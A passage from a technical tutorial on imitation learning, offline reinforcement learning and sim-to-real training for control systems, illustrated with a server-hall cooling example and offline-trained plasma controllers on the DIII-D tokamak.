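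*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous and the imitator is smooth and deterministic, even on a stable plant. An error that grows by 5% a step is 131 times as large after 100 steps. The paper also proves that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data is spread widely enough, which is a strong argument for adding noise during collection.

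### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice where the imitator needs it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. The expert runs some episodes, and the algorithm trains an imitator on them.
2. The imitator runs new episodes.
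3. The expert labels each state in those episodes with the action it would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds the labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new imitator and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the trainer keeps the imitator that did best on validation data.

For the new bound, let e be the error rate on the states that the imitator itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare a run in which the imitator controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. Only the action at step t separates them, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up T such differences leads from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the imitator:

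extra cost ≤ uTe

If u is 1, the bound for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is 1 again. In the branching table, an "off" command at 26.8 °C leads to seven steps above the limit, compared with none if the feedback rule acts throughout. If the imitator never reaches a state where a mistake adds more than seven such steps, u and the bound are both 7. But if a mistake can shut the hall down for good, there is no recovery for DAgger to teach, so u is close to T and the bound is again about T²e. The error rate may also exceed the original 1%, because the imitator now has to learn the right action in more kinds of states.

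DAgger requires partly trained imitators to control the plant. Ross and colleagues note that the first few may make many more mistakes than later ones. Those mistakes would overheat servers in a real hall, but in a gym a reset undoes them. The expert can also be a program, such as a planner that is too slow for live use but can label every state overnight.

Giving useful corrections is harder for human experts because constant switching between their actions and the policy's makes the system oscillate, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). A variant called HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand control back. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy for compounding errors.

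A gym also makes it tempting to use an expert that reads variables the imitator can't. Suppose the expert can read k and commands 6/k when the hall is at 25 °C. It commands 6 for a clean filter and 7.5 when k is 0.8. An imitator that sees only the temperature will learn to command something like 6.75, which is wrong in both cases, and more labels won't fix this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied imitators that see less than their expert does. Their errors grew strongly with episode length under cloning and less so under DAgger, and the results suggest that an imitator's inability to represent the expert matters more than a shortage of data. Giving the imitator a memory also helps here.

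DAgger isn't always necessary. Zhang and colleagues matched its performance on simulated robots with a single round of data, part clean and part noisy, without running the imitator to collect more. Their theory assumes a smooth plant and an expert that recovers from small disturbances, and they caution that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. In a gym with a programmed expert, extra labels take almost no effort to produce, so it makes sense to use both methods.

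### What to record

Data from so many sources is usable only if the log shows where each step came from.

| Field | Why the trainer needs it |
|---|---|
| Observations before and after the step | They are the controller's inputs |
| Intended and executed action | Noise or an actuator limit can make them differ |
| Probability of the chosen action | It allows estimates of how another controller would have done |
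| Reward and safety cost, separately | The operator may change the limit later |
| Termination and truncation flags | They determine the value after the last step |
| Hidden values, such as k | They help to explain failures, but must stay out of the controller's inputs |
| Behaviour policy and its version | Good and poor controllers need different treatment |
| Scenario, seed and sampling weight | They allow replay, data splits and corrected averages |
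| Simulator version and settings | The same seed can give a different episode in another version |
| Saved state from which a branch started | Branches from one state belong together |

Recording an action's probability when the controller chooses it is easy, but reconstructing it later is hard. A controller that picks one of five commands at random on 5% of steps, and its preferred command otherwise, chooses the preferred command with probability 0.96 and each of the others with probability 0.01. To estimate how a different controller would perform, an evaluator can weight each recorded action by its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. If the new controller always chooses a command that had a probability of 0.01 under the old one, that step gets a weight of 100. Later estimating the old probability as 0.02 would halve the weight. Fu and colleagues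 warn that such estimates introduce bias when the old controller had a memory or used information missing from the log.

Younis and colleagues' library covers much of what this table lists. It wraps a gym and records each step's observation, action, reward, end flags and additional information. It also stores seeds, software versions and any wrappers, which are layers of code that change the gym's behaviour. As in Gymnasium, action probabilities and safety costs have no fields of their own, so they go in the additional information.

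### Splitting by scenario

The hall's temperature at 10:05 is nearly the same as at 10:00, so if a script assigns individual steps to the training and test sets at random, almost every test step will have a close neighbour in the training set. Suppose the dataset has 288,000 steps from 1,000 day-long episodes, each with its own k and pattern of heat load. With only 1,000 values of k, a large model can learn to recognise an episode by its heat load and recall the right k. It then does very well on the test set but fails on a new day.

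The trainer should therefore assign whole scenarios to one set or the other. All runs with the same heat load and faults belong in the same set, whichever controller produced them, along with any branches from states saved in that scenario and any states that DAgger added later.

In *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues also separate the data by behaviour policy. They choose four policies of similar quality, collect training data with three and test data with the fourth. This shows whether a method works beyond the behaviour of the policies that produced its training data.

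### Public datasets as models of real logs

D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020, is a collection of datasets that covers many of the behaviour policies described above. The datasets typically have about a million steps. Some come from random or half-trained controllers, some from the whole history of a training run, and others from experts, planners or people. Each task with a simulated robot hand has only 25 human demonstrations. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), D4RL's locomotion datasets are still the most widely used in offline reinforcement learning.

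Qin and colleagues argue that much of this data is too varied to resemble real logs, because operators avoid experiments that could do harm. Real logs can also be short. A power network with week-long episodes produces only about 52 episodes a year. To imitate such logs, Qin and colleagues save policies at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of an expert's performance. In most of their tasks, the policy takes its usual action 80% of the time and a randomly varied one otherwise.

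They then compared how far offline algorithms improved on the behaviour policy. For CQL, the best algorithm in their study, the gains on the medium-quality datasets were as follows, on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Simulated robot | Gain on D4RL | Gain on NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Hopper | 54.6 | 22.5 |
| Walker2d | 63.7 | 14.3 |

Across four algorithms, the gain was larger on D4RL in 10 of 12 comparisons. The datasets aren't perfectly matched, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. Increasing the number of NeoRL episodes from 1,000 to 10,000 improved only three of seven algorithms, which supports the coverage explanation because extra episodes would help little if they mostly repeated the same behaviour.

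Both collections now have successors. Gao et al. (2025) made the data even more conservative in *NeoRL-2* and added delayed effects and outside disturbances. The tasks draw on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, according to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026). That paper's new algorithm came first on four of the seven datasets.

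The original D4RL data depends on software that nobody maintains, and it lacks the settings needed to produce it again. In November 2026, Younis and colleagues described a regenerated version with stored seeds and public scripts, part of a collection of 338 datasets. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable because the data differs. For example, behaviour cloning scores higher on the regenerated maze tasks for a four-legged robot.

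NeoRL and NeoRL-2 resemble the log of a running plant more closely than D4RL does, although most of their data also comes from simulators. D4RL's mixtures are closer to what engineers can produce in their own gym, where a poor controller does no damage.

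## Training from a fixed set of episodes

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains on recorded episodes from a gym, or on the log of a real plant, without collecting new data. This is usually unnecessary with a fast, accurate gym, because the algorithm can test its estimates in new episodes, but a fixed dataset is sometimes the better choice.

One such case is a slow simulator. If each simulated step takes ten seconds and an algorithm needs ten million fresh steps, one computer will take more than three years to simulate them. A dataset of 100,000 steps takes 12 days to produce, and every later training run can reuse it. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, describe this problem for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped fusion devices that hold hot plasma in magnetic fields. Physics simulators of tokamaks are already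 slow, and a learning algorithm's random commands often slow them further by making their equations harder to solve.

Real logs are also worth using when they contain effects that the gym's designer left out. A year of records from the server hall reflects its actual airflow, filters and thermometer.

A fixed dataset makes training easier to reproduce. In a gym, changing the algorithm changes the controller and therefore the episodes, so two versions of the algorithm learn from different data. With a fixed dataset, any difference between their results comes from the algorithms or their random seeds.

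### Why an untried action can look best

Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the controller will choose the best action at every later step. For each recorded step, which leads from state s through action a to reward r and next state s′, it moves its estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Consider a plant with one state and two actions. Action A earns 1 point and changes nothing, so with γ at 0.9 its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Action B shuts the plant down for good and is worth 0. The log contains only A, and the network that stores the estimates happens to start with a guess of 20 for B. The first update gives

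Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19

Further updates leave the estimate for A at 19. No recorded step contains B, so no update corrects its estimate of 20, and the finished controller picks B and shuts the plant down. The false estimate for B has also nearly doubled the estimate for A, even though the log's data on A are perfect.

Researchers call this extrapolation error. In a gym, the error would soon disappear because the controller would try B, record a value of 0 and then lower its estimate for A to 10. Without a gym, the algorithm can take the maximum over logged actions only. The update becomes Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 Q(A), which takes the estimate from 19 to 18.1, then 17.29, and eventually to 10. The controller must also choose only from logged actions when it acts, because its estimate for B is still 20.

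Taking a maximum tends to pick out overestimates like the guess of 20. Suppose ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 points too high on average. Each update passes this excess back to an earlier state, where another maximum adds to it. With γ at 0.9, the total approaches 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 14 points.

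Schoellig and colleagues call distribution shift a key challenge of offline reinforcement learning because the learned controller may encounter state-action combinations that the dataset hardly covers. As the example shows, this is worse than an ordinary gap in the data because the algorithm is biased toward the unfamiliar actions whose values it overestimates most.

### Staying near the recorded actions

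Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate values. It trains the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded steps, so it copies mistakes along with good decisions.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the Q-learning update but limits the maximum to actions that the behaviour policy was reasonably likely to take. With only a few possible actions, BCQ estimates how often the behaviour policy chose each one and excludes those below a set fraction of the most common action's probability. With continuous actions, a second network proposes actions similar to the recorded ones. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, date the field's rapid growth from BCQ's appearance in late 2018.

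The cutoff can exclude useful actions too. The hall controller described earlier chooses its preferred command with probability 0.96 and each of the other four with probability 0.01. With a cutoff of 30%, BCQ discards all four alternatives and imitates the old controller, even where another command has better results in the log. A cutoff below 1% would admit them, but it would also admit actions with very little data.

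TD3+BC adds a cloning term to an existing algorithm for continuous actions, TD3. It chooses the policy that maximises

w Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

averaged over the recorded pairs of s and a. If the recorded command is 6 and w Q rises by 1 for each extra unit of cooling, the best compromise is 6.5. The method is easy to add and has one main setting, w. Its weakness is that it measures distance from the recorded action without asking whether that action was any good. It can also land between two sensible choices. If one operator answers a warm hall with a command of 12 and another with 4 and a longer wait, the squared distance pulls the controller towards 8, which neither of them used.

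### Lowering doubtful values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the algorithm consider every action but pushes down the estimates of actions that the log doesn't support. For each recorded step, it minimises

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ (Q(s, a) − target)²

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first is large when some action has a higher estimate than the recorded one, and α sets its weight.

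When the estimates are 19 for A and 20 for B, the first term pushes A up and B down, each with a force of 0.73α. The second term counters only the push on A, so B keeps falling. Once B is below A, the maximum is A's estimate, which then starts to return to 10. When B is 5 points below A, the force is down to 0.007α, so the penalty hardly distorts the result.

CQL's drawback is that it is too conservative, because it lowers the estimates of good untried actions as well as bad ones. A large α leaves the controller close to the old policy, but a small α may not be enough to correct an estimate that is falsely high.

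### Learning without asking about untried actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never calculates the value of an action missing from the log. It learns a separate function V(s), which estimates the value of the better recorded actions in a state, and uses r + γ V(s′) as the target for Q. To fit V, it multiplies the squared error by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where Q is below V. If τ is 0.5, V is the average of the recorded actions' values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of those values.

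Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 10 and 4. With τ at 0.5, V is 7, and with τ at 0.9, it is 9.4. But if the better action makes up only 1% of the records, V is 4.5 even with τ at 0.9. IQL therefore tends to undervalue states where the behaviour policy rarely took the good action, and raising τ to correct for this makes V more sensitive to errors in Q.

Once it has Q and V, IQL trains the controller through advantage weighting, which other methods also use. The controller imitates the log, but each recorded action counts in proportion to

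exp( β (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

The difference Q − V is the action's advantage over the state's usual value. With β at 0, this is plain cloning. If two equally common actions have advantages of +1 and −1, the controller learns to choose the better one 88% of the time with a β of 1, and 99.8% of the time with a β of 3. A high β also lets a few actions with overestimated values dominate the training. At any β, training only reweights the logged actions, so the controller can't discover a command that nobody tried.

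### Learned models with an uncertainty penalty

The methods so far learn directly from recorded steps. Another approach fits a model of the plant to the log, then uses that model as a gym. An algorithm can exploit the model's errors, so MOPO and MOReL train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the log contains little relevant data.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, giving r − w u(s, a), where u measures the models' uncertainty about the next state. In MOReL, if the models disagree by more than a set amount, the simulated episode goes to a halted state with a large negative reward.

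The server hall example illustrates the penalty's effect. Two pairs of values fitted the earlier log, recorded at a constant command of 6: a heat load of 6 with k at 0.8, and a heat load of 7.2 with k at 1. Here, u is the gap between their predictions, and the hall is at 26.5 °C.

| Command | Next temperature in each model | Average reward | With penalty, w = 1 | With penalty, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
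| 6 | 26.74 and 26.74 °C | −1.74 | −1.74 | −1.74 |
| 10 | 26.10 and 25.94 °C | −1.02 | −1.18 | −1.82 |

Both models predict that a command of 10 is better than a command of 6. With w at 5, MOPO still gives 10 a lower immediate reward, because the penalty depends on how much the models disagree, regardless of whether the disagreement matters. MOReL would also favor 6 if its threshold were 0.1 °C. If the penalty is too small, however, the controller may exploit an error that all the models share. Finding the right penalty size usually takes trials on the real plant, or in a separate gym that is more accurate than the learned models.

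### When plain imitation wins

Prudencio and colleagues give several reasons to expect these methods to outperform imitation. An algorithm that estimates values can separate good decisions from bad ones, and it can combine the good parts of different runs. Both advantages need variety in the log, because if a competent controller did almost the same thing every day, there is little to separate or combine.

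Qin and colleagues tested this on the cautious datasets of NeoRL. They compared six offline algorithms with cloning on 52 tasks, and in 152 of the 312 comparisons the algorithm failed to beat cloning. These are the average ranks of several methods among the ten policies they compared, with 1 as the best:

| Method | Settings chosen by testing in the real environment | Settings chosen from recorded data |
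|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 |
| CRR, which weights actions by advantage | 4.00 | 4.56 |
| Old controller with its noise removed | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 |
| BCQ | 6.08 | 6.10 |
| MOPO | 7.69 | 8.13 |

Only CQL was significantly better than cloning, and only when Qin and colleagues could run every candidate policy in the test environment and keep the best. When they had to choose a policy by estimating its value from recorded data, CQL did worse than cloning. Most of CQL's advantage therefore depended on finding the right settings.

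An engineer who trains on real logs can still run every candidate in the gym and choose among them, which is close to the first column if the gym ranks controllers correctly. Without such a test, it is safer to clone a good controller or keep the old one.

Methods that do more than imitate have an advantage when the data contains little behaviour worth copying. MOPO had the worst average rank of the six algorithms, but it and BREMEN, which also learns a model, beat the rest by a wide margin on low- and medium-quality data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

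### Adding a limit on safety cost

A controller can earn a high reward and still break a safety limit. Constrained methods therefore estimate reward and safety cost separately. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, state the usual problem: maximise the expected reward J_r(π) while the expected cost J_c(π) stays at or below a limit ε. A common way to solve it is to introduce a price λ for exceeding the limit:

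min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − ε)

The algorithm raises λ when the controller exceeds the limit and lowers it when the controller is below the limit. The operator therefore sets the limit directly instead of guessing the penalty that would enforce it.

The limit applies only to an average, like the budget in the race-car test. Suppose a bold hall controller scores −10 and spends four steps per episode above 27 °C, while a cautious one scores −14 and spends none. If the limit is one step per episode on average, the best solution is to use the bold controller in a quarter of episodes and the cautious one in the rest. This gives an average score of −13 and an average of one step above 27 °C, but the episodes run by the bold controller still have four.

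Extrapolation error works in the opposite direction for costs. The algorithm selects actions with low estimated costs, so it favors untried actions whose costs it underestimates. Tao and colleagues generate additional actions, some outside the log, and use a classifier to pick out the unsafe or unfamiliar ones. They then lower the estimated reward of those actions and raise their estimated cost to correct for both errors.

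Tao and colleagues also score recorded states by the worst discounted cost that follows, instead of the cost at the current step. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps before the hall overheats gets a score of 0.73 even if its own temperature is within the limit. The score gives an early warning, but it depends on which controller was running when the data was recorded. If the hall overheated from 26.8 °C under a poor controller, that state gets a high score even though a better controller could have recovered. They report better safety than earlier methods, but only on simulated benchmarks.

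None of these methods can learn the limit from a log with no violations. If the hall never passed 27 °C, every recorded cost is zero, and the data doesn't distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones. Running a deliberately poor controller in a gym can provide episodes that exceed the limit.

### An offline controller on a fusion device

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, has completed more than 100,000 runs, called shots, since 1986. Each shot lasts only a few seconds and is very expensive, so nobody can train a controller there by trial and error. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (Char, Abbate and colleagues, 2023) trained a controller on data from past shots, then tested it on the machine.

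The controller had two targets. One was normalised pressure, which compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field. The other was differential rotation, the difference in rotation speed between two layers, which may help keep the plasma stable. To reach these targets, it set the total power and torque of eight beams that shoot particles into the plasma.

Char and colleagues first trained a large set of slightly different neural networks on 15,534 shots to predict the plasma's state 100 milliseconds ahead. The controller had to work with models drawn from across this set. It trained in simulated episodes that started from recorded states, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from fresh episodes and limits how much each update can change the policy. To choose among the finished controllers, the team tested them on a second set of models trained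 on additional shots.

They didn't add a MOPO-style uncertainty penalty. Setting its size would have required trials on the real device, and their models often stayed accurate for a whole shot, which weakened the case for one. But on the most recent tenth of the shots, the models' one-step predictions explained only 46% of the variation in normalised pressure and 43% in the main component of rotation. The models were also overconfident, partly because newer shots differed from older ones.

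Before testing feedback control, Char and colleagues used the models to choose a fixed schedule of beam power and torque. On the real device, this schedule brought the pressure very close to its target of 1.75. Differential rotation stayed below its target but was higher than in the earlier shot they had based the test on.

Feedback control of pressure partly worked. The controller raised the beam power as the targets rose and brought the pressure close to them. At the last target, it overshot and began to oscillate, and then a disruption ended control of the plasma. Char and colleagues later found a bug that, when the beams were in heavy use, made their power change by more than the controller requested. The bug may have caused the oscillation. In simulated replays that reached the higher pressures, the controller neither overshot nor oscillated. Char and colleagues had no time to test DIII-D's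 existing pressure controllers under the same conditions, but they expect those would have been more reliable.

Feedback control of rotation mostly failed. The controller sometimes changed the torque in the right direction, but soon reversed the change when rotation fell too quickly. In later replays, the learned model couldn't reach the targets in that shot either, so a replay beforehand might have given some warning. Each kind of feedback had only one reported shot, enough to show that a controller trained on logs can act sensibly on the device, but far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

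### Newer results from the same device

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, May 2026) addresses the harder task of controlling rotation at every depth of the plasma, from core to edge. The team trained 25 models on about 18,000 shots and compared a range of algorithms before choosing one for the device. Bao and colleagues ran a similar comparison in June with a larger set of test shots. Both groups tested their controllers in a learned model of DIII-D. The table gives the average tracking error for the main methods; lower is better.

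| Method | Rotation, 3 shots (Sonker and colleagues) | Rotation, 300 shots (Bao and colleagues) | Temperature, 300 shots (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.5 | 17.8 | 0.323 |
| TD3+BC | 58.7 | 13.1 | 0.301 |
| CQL | 80.8 | 13.6 | 0.362 |
| IQL | 54.5 | 16.2 | 0.302 |
| MOPO | 84.6 | 8.7 | 0.193 |
| PPO inside learned models | 29.5 | 9.4 | 0.240 |

In the first comparison, imitation beat nine of the 12 other methods, and MOPO was among the worst. In the second, MOPO was the most consistent method across four quantities, and offline methods beat imitation in 31 of 44 cases, although Bao and colleagues write as if offline methods always beat it.

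The source of the training data may explain much of the difference. Bao and colleagues replaced the measured plasma response in each shot with a model's predictions, trained the controllers on those predictions, and tested them in the same model, so the training data matched the test environment. In the May study, imitation and the methods that learn directly from recorded steps were trained on real measurements but tested in a learned model. PPO had an advantage in that study because it trained on the same 25 models that formed the test environment, combined in a different way. Neither table shows which method would do best on the real device.

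Sonker and colleagues chose PPO and ran it on DIII-D for one reported shot. The controller changed several actuators together, and rotation followed the targets but with a steady error, whereas in simulation the controller tracked its targets well. A jump near the core remained unexplained.

The main suspected cause is a difference in sensing. The models had learned from smooth reconstructions of the plasma that analysts calculate after a shot, but during a shot the controller receives faster and noisier estimates. Some heating systems and beams also had faults that day of a kind the training had not covered.

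In November, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly addressed the difference in sensing. The team trained a converter on about 5,000 shots that had both kinds of data, to turn smooth reconstructions into realistic, noisy live signals. The plasma model still ran on the smooth data, which also determined the reward, but the controller received only the converted signals. In simulated tests on converted signals, training with the converter improved the rotation score from −1,032 to −405, and from −1,544 to −482 in a test environment built from a different kind of network.

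The controller also received a summary of the recent past from a network trained to imitate the plasma models' memory. This helped it distinguish phases of a shot that look alike at one moment but develop differently. In simulations without the live-signal problem, the summary improved the rotation score from −383 to −299, and it worked better than giving the controller its last ten observations or a memory of its own.

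The hardware results were mixed. In one shot, the typical error in rotation was 20% of the average target. In the other, the error in electron temperature was 52%. Nearly all of the temperature error came from the plasma being too hot, and the temperature had already been rising sharply when the controller took over. No shot used the earlier controller for comparison, so the hardware tests don't show how much the converter helped. Sonker and colleagues present them as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence.

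### Whether more data solves the problem

More data helps if it contains something new. In NeoRL, going from 100 to 1,000 cautious episodes improved five of seven algorithms, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 improved only three. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a contrasting case in which Yarats and colleagues collected varied data by exploring without a reward, then added rewards for particular tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better on this data than specialised offline methods, because the broad coverage left fewer untried actions whose value it could overestimate.

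Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, varied the amount of training data separately from its breadth. They collected four datasets from a physics simulator that stood in for EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak. One dataset kept the physics and the target current fixed, two varied one of these, and the last varied both. They then trained a neural network to predict the plasma's behavior from each dataset at four sizes.

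With the narrow dataset, increasing the number of runs from 500 to 5,000 cut the prediction error in familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135 but raised it in unfamiliar conditions from 0.960 to 1.060. The broadest dataset was the only one for which the average error fell with every increase in size, from 0.528 to 0.381 overall.

Shi and colleagues then trained a controller with PPO inside each of the largest models and ran it in the physics simulator under six conditions:

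| What the dataset varied | Average prediction error | Conditions completed | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model with the lowest prediction error did not produce the most durable controller. Its controller failed once, 43% of the way through the run, while the controller trained on varied physics failed only near the end. Each combination had only one controller and one run, so the order of the last three could easily change if the test were repeated. The two models trained on varied physics also received the physics values as inputs, so the varied data alone may not explain their results.

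Even excellent coverage may not be enough for long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built datasets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size, for four difficult simulated tasks. In the hardest, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes. They gave the algorithms exact states instead of images and removed goals that might lie outside the data. They tested four standard methods, including IQL and cloning. None could solve all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. A network 35 times larger didn't solve the problem either.

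The algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same script, so poor coverage is an unlikely cause. Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Q-learning bases each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so small errors add up. If each update adds an error of 0.01 and there is no discount, a task with 4,096 steps accumulates an error of about 41.

One remedy is to add up n recorded rewards before using an estimate:

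target = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₙ)

With n at 64, the same task needs only 64 estimates in a row, and the accumulated error falls to 0.64 if each still adds 0.01. In a simple test task, Park and colleagues found that 64-step targets held up better than one-step targets as the task grew longer. The drawback is that the n rewards come from the behaviour policy's actions, including its mistakes. Their method, SHARSA, also divides the controller's job into choosing an intermediate goal and reaching it. It generally gave the best results on the four tasks, all simulated. They didn't test methods that learn a model of the plant.

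These results are compatible with the success of large datasets elsewhere. According to the survey, Kumar and colleagues trained one policy on 40 Atari games, and it exceeded human-level performance on average. Its results improved as the data and the network grew. Park and colleagues distinguish learning more tasks from learning harder ones, and their negative result concerns harder tasks.

A larger log from a real plant often includes older data. DIII-D's records span more than a decade of upgrades to its sensors, actuators and walls, and Sonker and colleagues note that repeating the commands of an old shot no longer gives the same plasma. Similarly, if the server hall's operator replaced the chiller a year ago, nine years of a ten-year log would come from the old chiller. Engineers can record the date and equipment with each episode and give recent data more weight, but they then have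 fewer useful steps than the size of the log suggests.

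## Training inside the simulator for a different real world

A fast gym lets an algorithm run and adjust its controller as many times as the computing budget allows, instead of learning from a fixed set of episodes. The resulting controller fits the simulated plant, so the trainer also has to prepare it for a real plant that behaves differently.

### Thousands of plants at once

Modern simulators can run thousands of copies of a plant in parallel on graphics processors. One round of training for the server hall could go like this:

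1. Reset 4,096 simulated halls to different starting temperatures.
2. Run the current controller in all of them for 24 steps (two hours), with some randomness in its commands.
3. Estimate the advantage of each command over the state's usual value.
4. Make commands with a positive advantage more likely, discard the data and start again.

Each round produces 98,304 steps, or 341 days of operation. The algorithm discards them because they describe the controller before the adjustment.

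PPO, the algorithm that trained the fusion controllers in the previous section, limits how far each round can move the controller. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded action under the adjusted controller, divided by its probability when the old controller took it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a command with a probability of 10% turned out well. Raising its probability above 12% gains nothing more in that round, so one lucky result can't change the controller much.

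Nothing in this procedure refers to the real plant. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in closed-loop guarantees for this kind of reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant.

### A setting that nominal training can't choose

Suppose the hall's controller is u = 6 + K(T − 25), and training only has to find K, the gain that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In a gym where the cooling efficiency k is 1 and every episode starts at 25 °C, a command of 6 cancels the heat exactly, so the controller holds 25 °C and gets a perfect score of zero with any K. That includes K = 0, which makes the controller ignore the thermometer, and K = 11, which would make it swing between off and full power after the slightest disturbance.

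With a clogged filter, the hall settles where cooling equals heat, or k(6 + K(T − 25)) = 6. Solving for the error gives

T − 25 = 6(1 − k) / (kK)

At k = 0.7 this is 2.57/K, so K must exceed about 1.29 to keep the hall under 27 °C.

| K | Settles at, k = 1 | Settles at, k = 0.85 | Settles at, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.00 °C | 27.12 °C | 30.14 °C |
| 1 | 25.00 °C | 26.06 °C | 27.57 °C |
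| 1.5 | 25.00 °C | 25.71 °C | 26.71 °C |
| 3 | 25.00 °C | 25.35 °C | 25.86 °C |

Varying the starting temperature makes training favor some gains over others, but not necessarily the right ones. If readings arrive five minutes late, the fastest correction that doesn't overshoot at k = 1 has a K of 1.25. A controller trained to meet exactly that goal would settle at 27.06 °C, just above the limit, once k falls to 0.7.

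### Fitting the simulator to the plant

The most direct remedy is to find the real value of k and put it in the gym. If f is the gym's prediction of the next state and ξ stands for its adjustable parameters, engineers choose the ξ that minimises

Σ ( x(next) − f(x, u; ξ) )²

over the recorded steps. Aljalbout and colleagues report that engineers fit delays and control rates in the same way as masses and friction, and increasingly repeat the fit after each round of real tests. Where the equations themselves are wrong, another option is to correct the actions. In one method they describe, a learned model converts each simulated action into the real action that would produce the same movement. For a gym with k at 1 and a hall with k at 0.8, it would multiply every command by 1.25.

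The simulator that most closely matches the real system isn't always the best one for training. According to the survey, models that were most accurate near high-scoring states led to better control than models with uniform accuracy. In another study, simulator parameters chosen for the resulting controller's performance worked better than the most likely parameter values.

A fitted value also goes out of date. A gym with last spring's k of 0.95 prepares a controller for last spring's filter.

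### Randomising the parameters

Domain randomisation draws new parameters for every episode, so that the controller has to work for all of them. It looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a gym with parameters ξ, and the trainer chooses the distribution p. The controller doesn't observe ξ.

If k varies evenly between 0.7 and 1, the average settled error is 1.13/K, so training can now reduce the error by raising K, which it could not do at k = 1. But the objective is an average, and a good average can include failures. With K = 1, the halls settle at 26.13 °C on average, well below the limit, but all those with k below 0.75, one hall in six, settle above it.

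Worst-case training replaces the average with the least favourable parameters in a set Ξ:

π* = argmax over π of min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ)

One way to approximate this is to train a second agent that earns reward when the controller does badly. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, the second agent applies disturbances to destabilise the controller. These disturbances need limits, because an agent that could set k to 0.4 would only produce halls that no controller can keep cool.

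Too wide a range also makes the controller worse in ordinary conditions. If readings again arrive five minutes late, a K of 1.5 is enough for a range of k from 0.7 to 1. It brings a clean hall from a steady 26 °C to within 0.1 °C of the target in 20 minutes, with almost no overshoot. If the trainer extends the range down to 0.5, K has to be at least 3. The same clean hall then drops to 24.56 °C, rises above the target again and takes 40 minutes to settle. The operator gets this worse control every day, even though somebody may replace the filter long before k reaches 0.5.

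If the range also extends up to a powerful chiller with a k of 2, no single K works across it. At k = 0.5, K must be above 3 to keep the hall under 27 °C. At k = 2, with the delay, any K of 2.5 or more produces swings that never die out. Training would still produce a controller, but it would fail at one or both ends of the range.

A sensible range therefore covers what the real plant might plausibly do, and real data can help set it. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one method that estimates the ranges from an existing dataset and another that adjusts them after real trials.

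### Recognising the plant from its recent behaviour

A controller with a memory avoids the compromise, because it can work out which plant it has and act accordingly. In the hall, even an unknown heat load is no obstacle if the controller tries two different commands:

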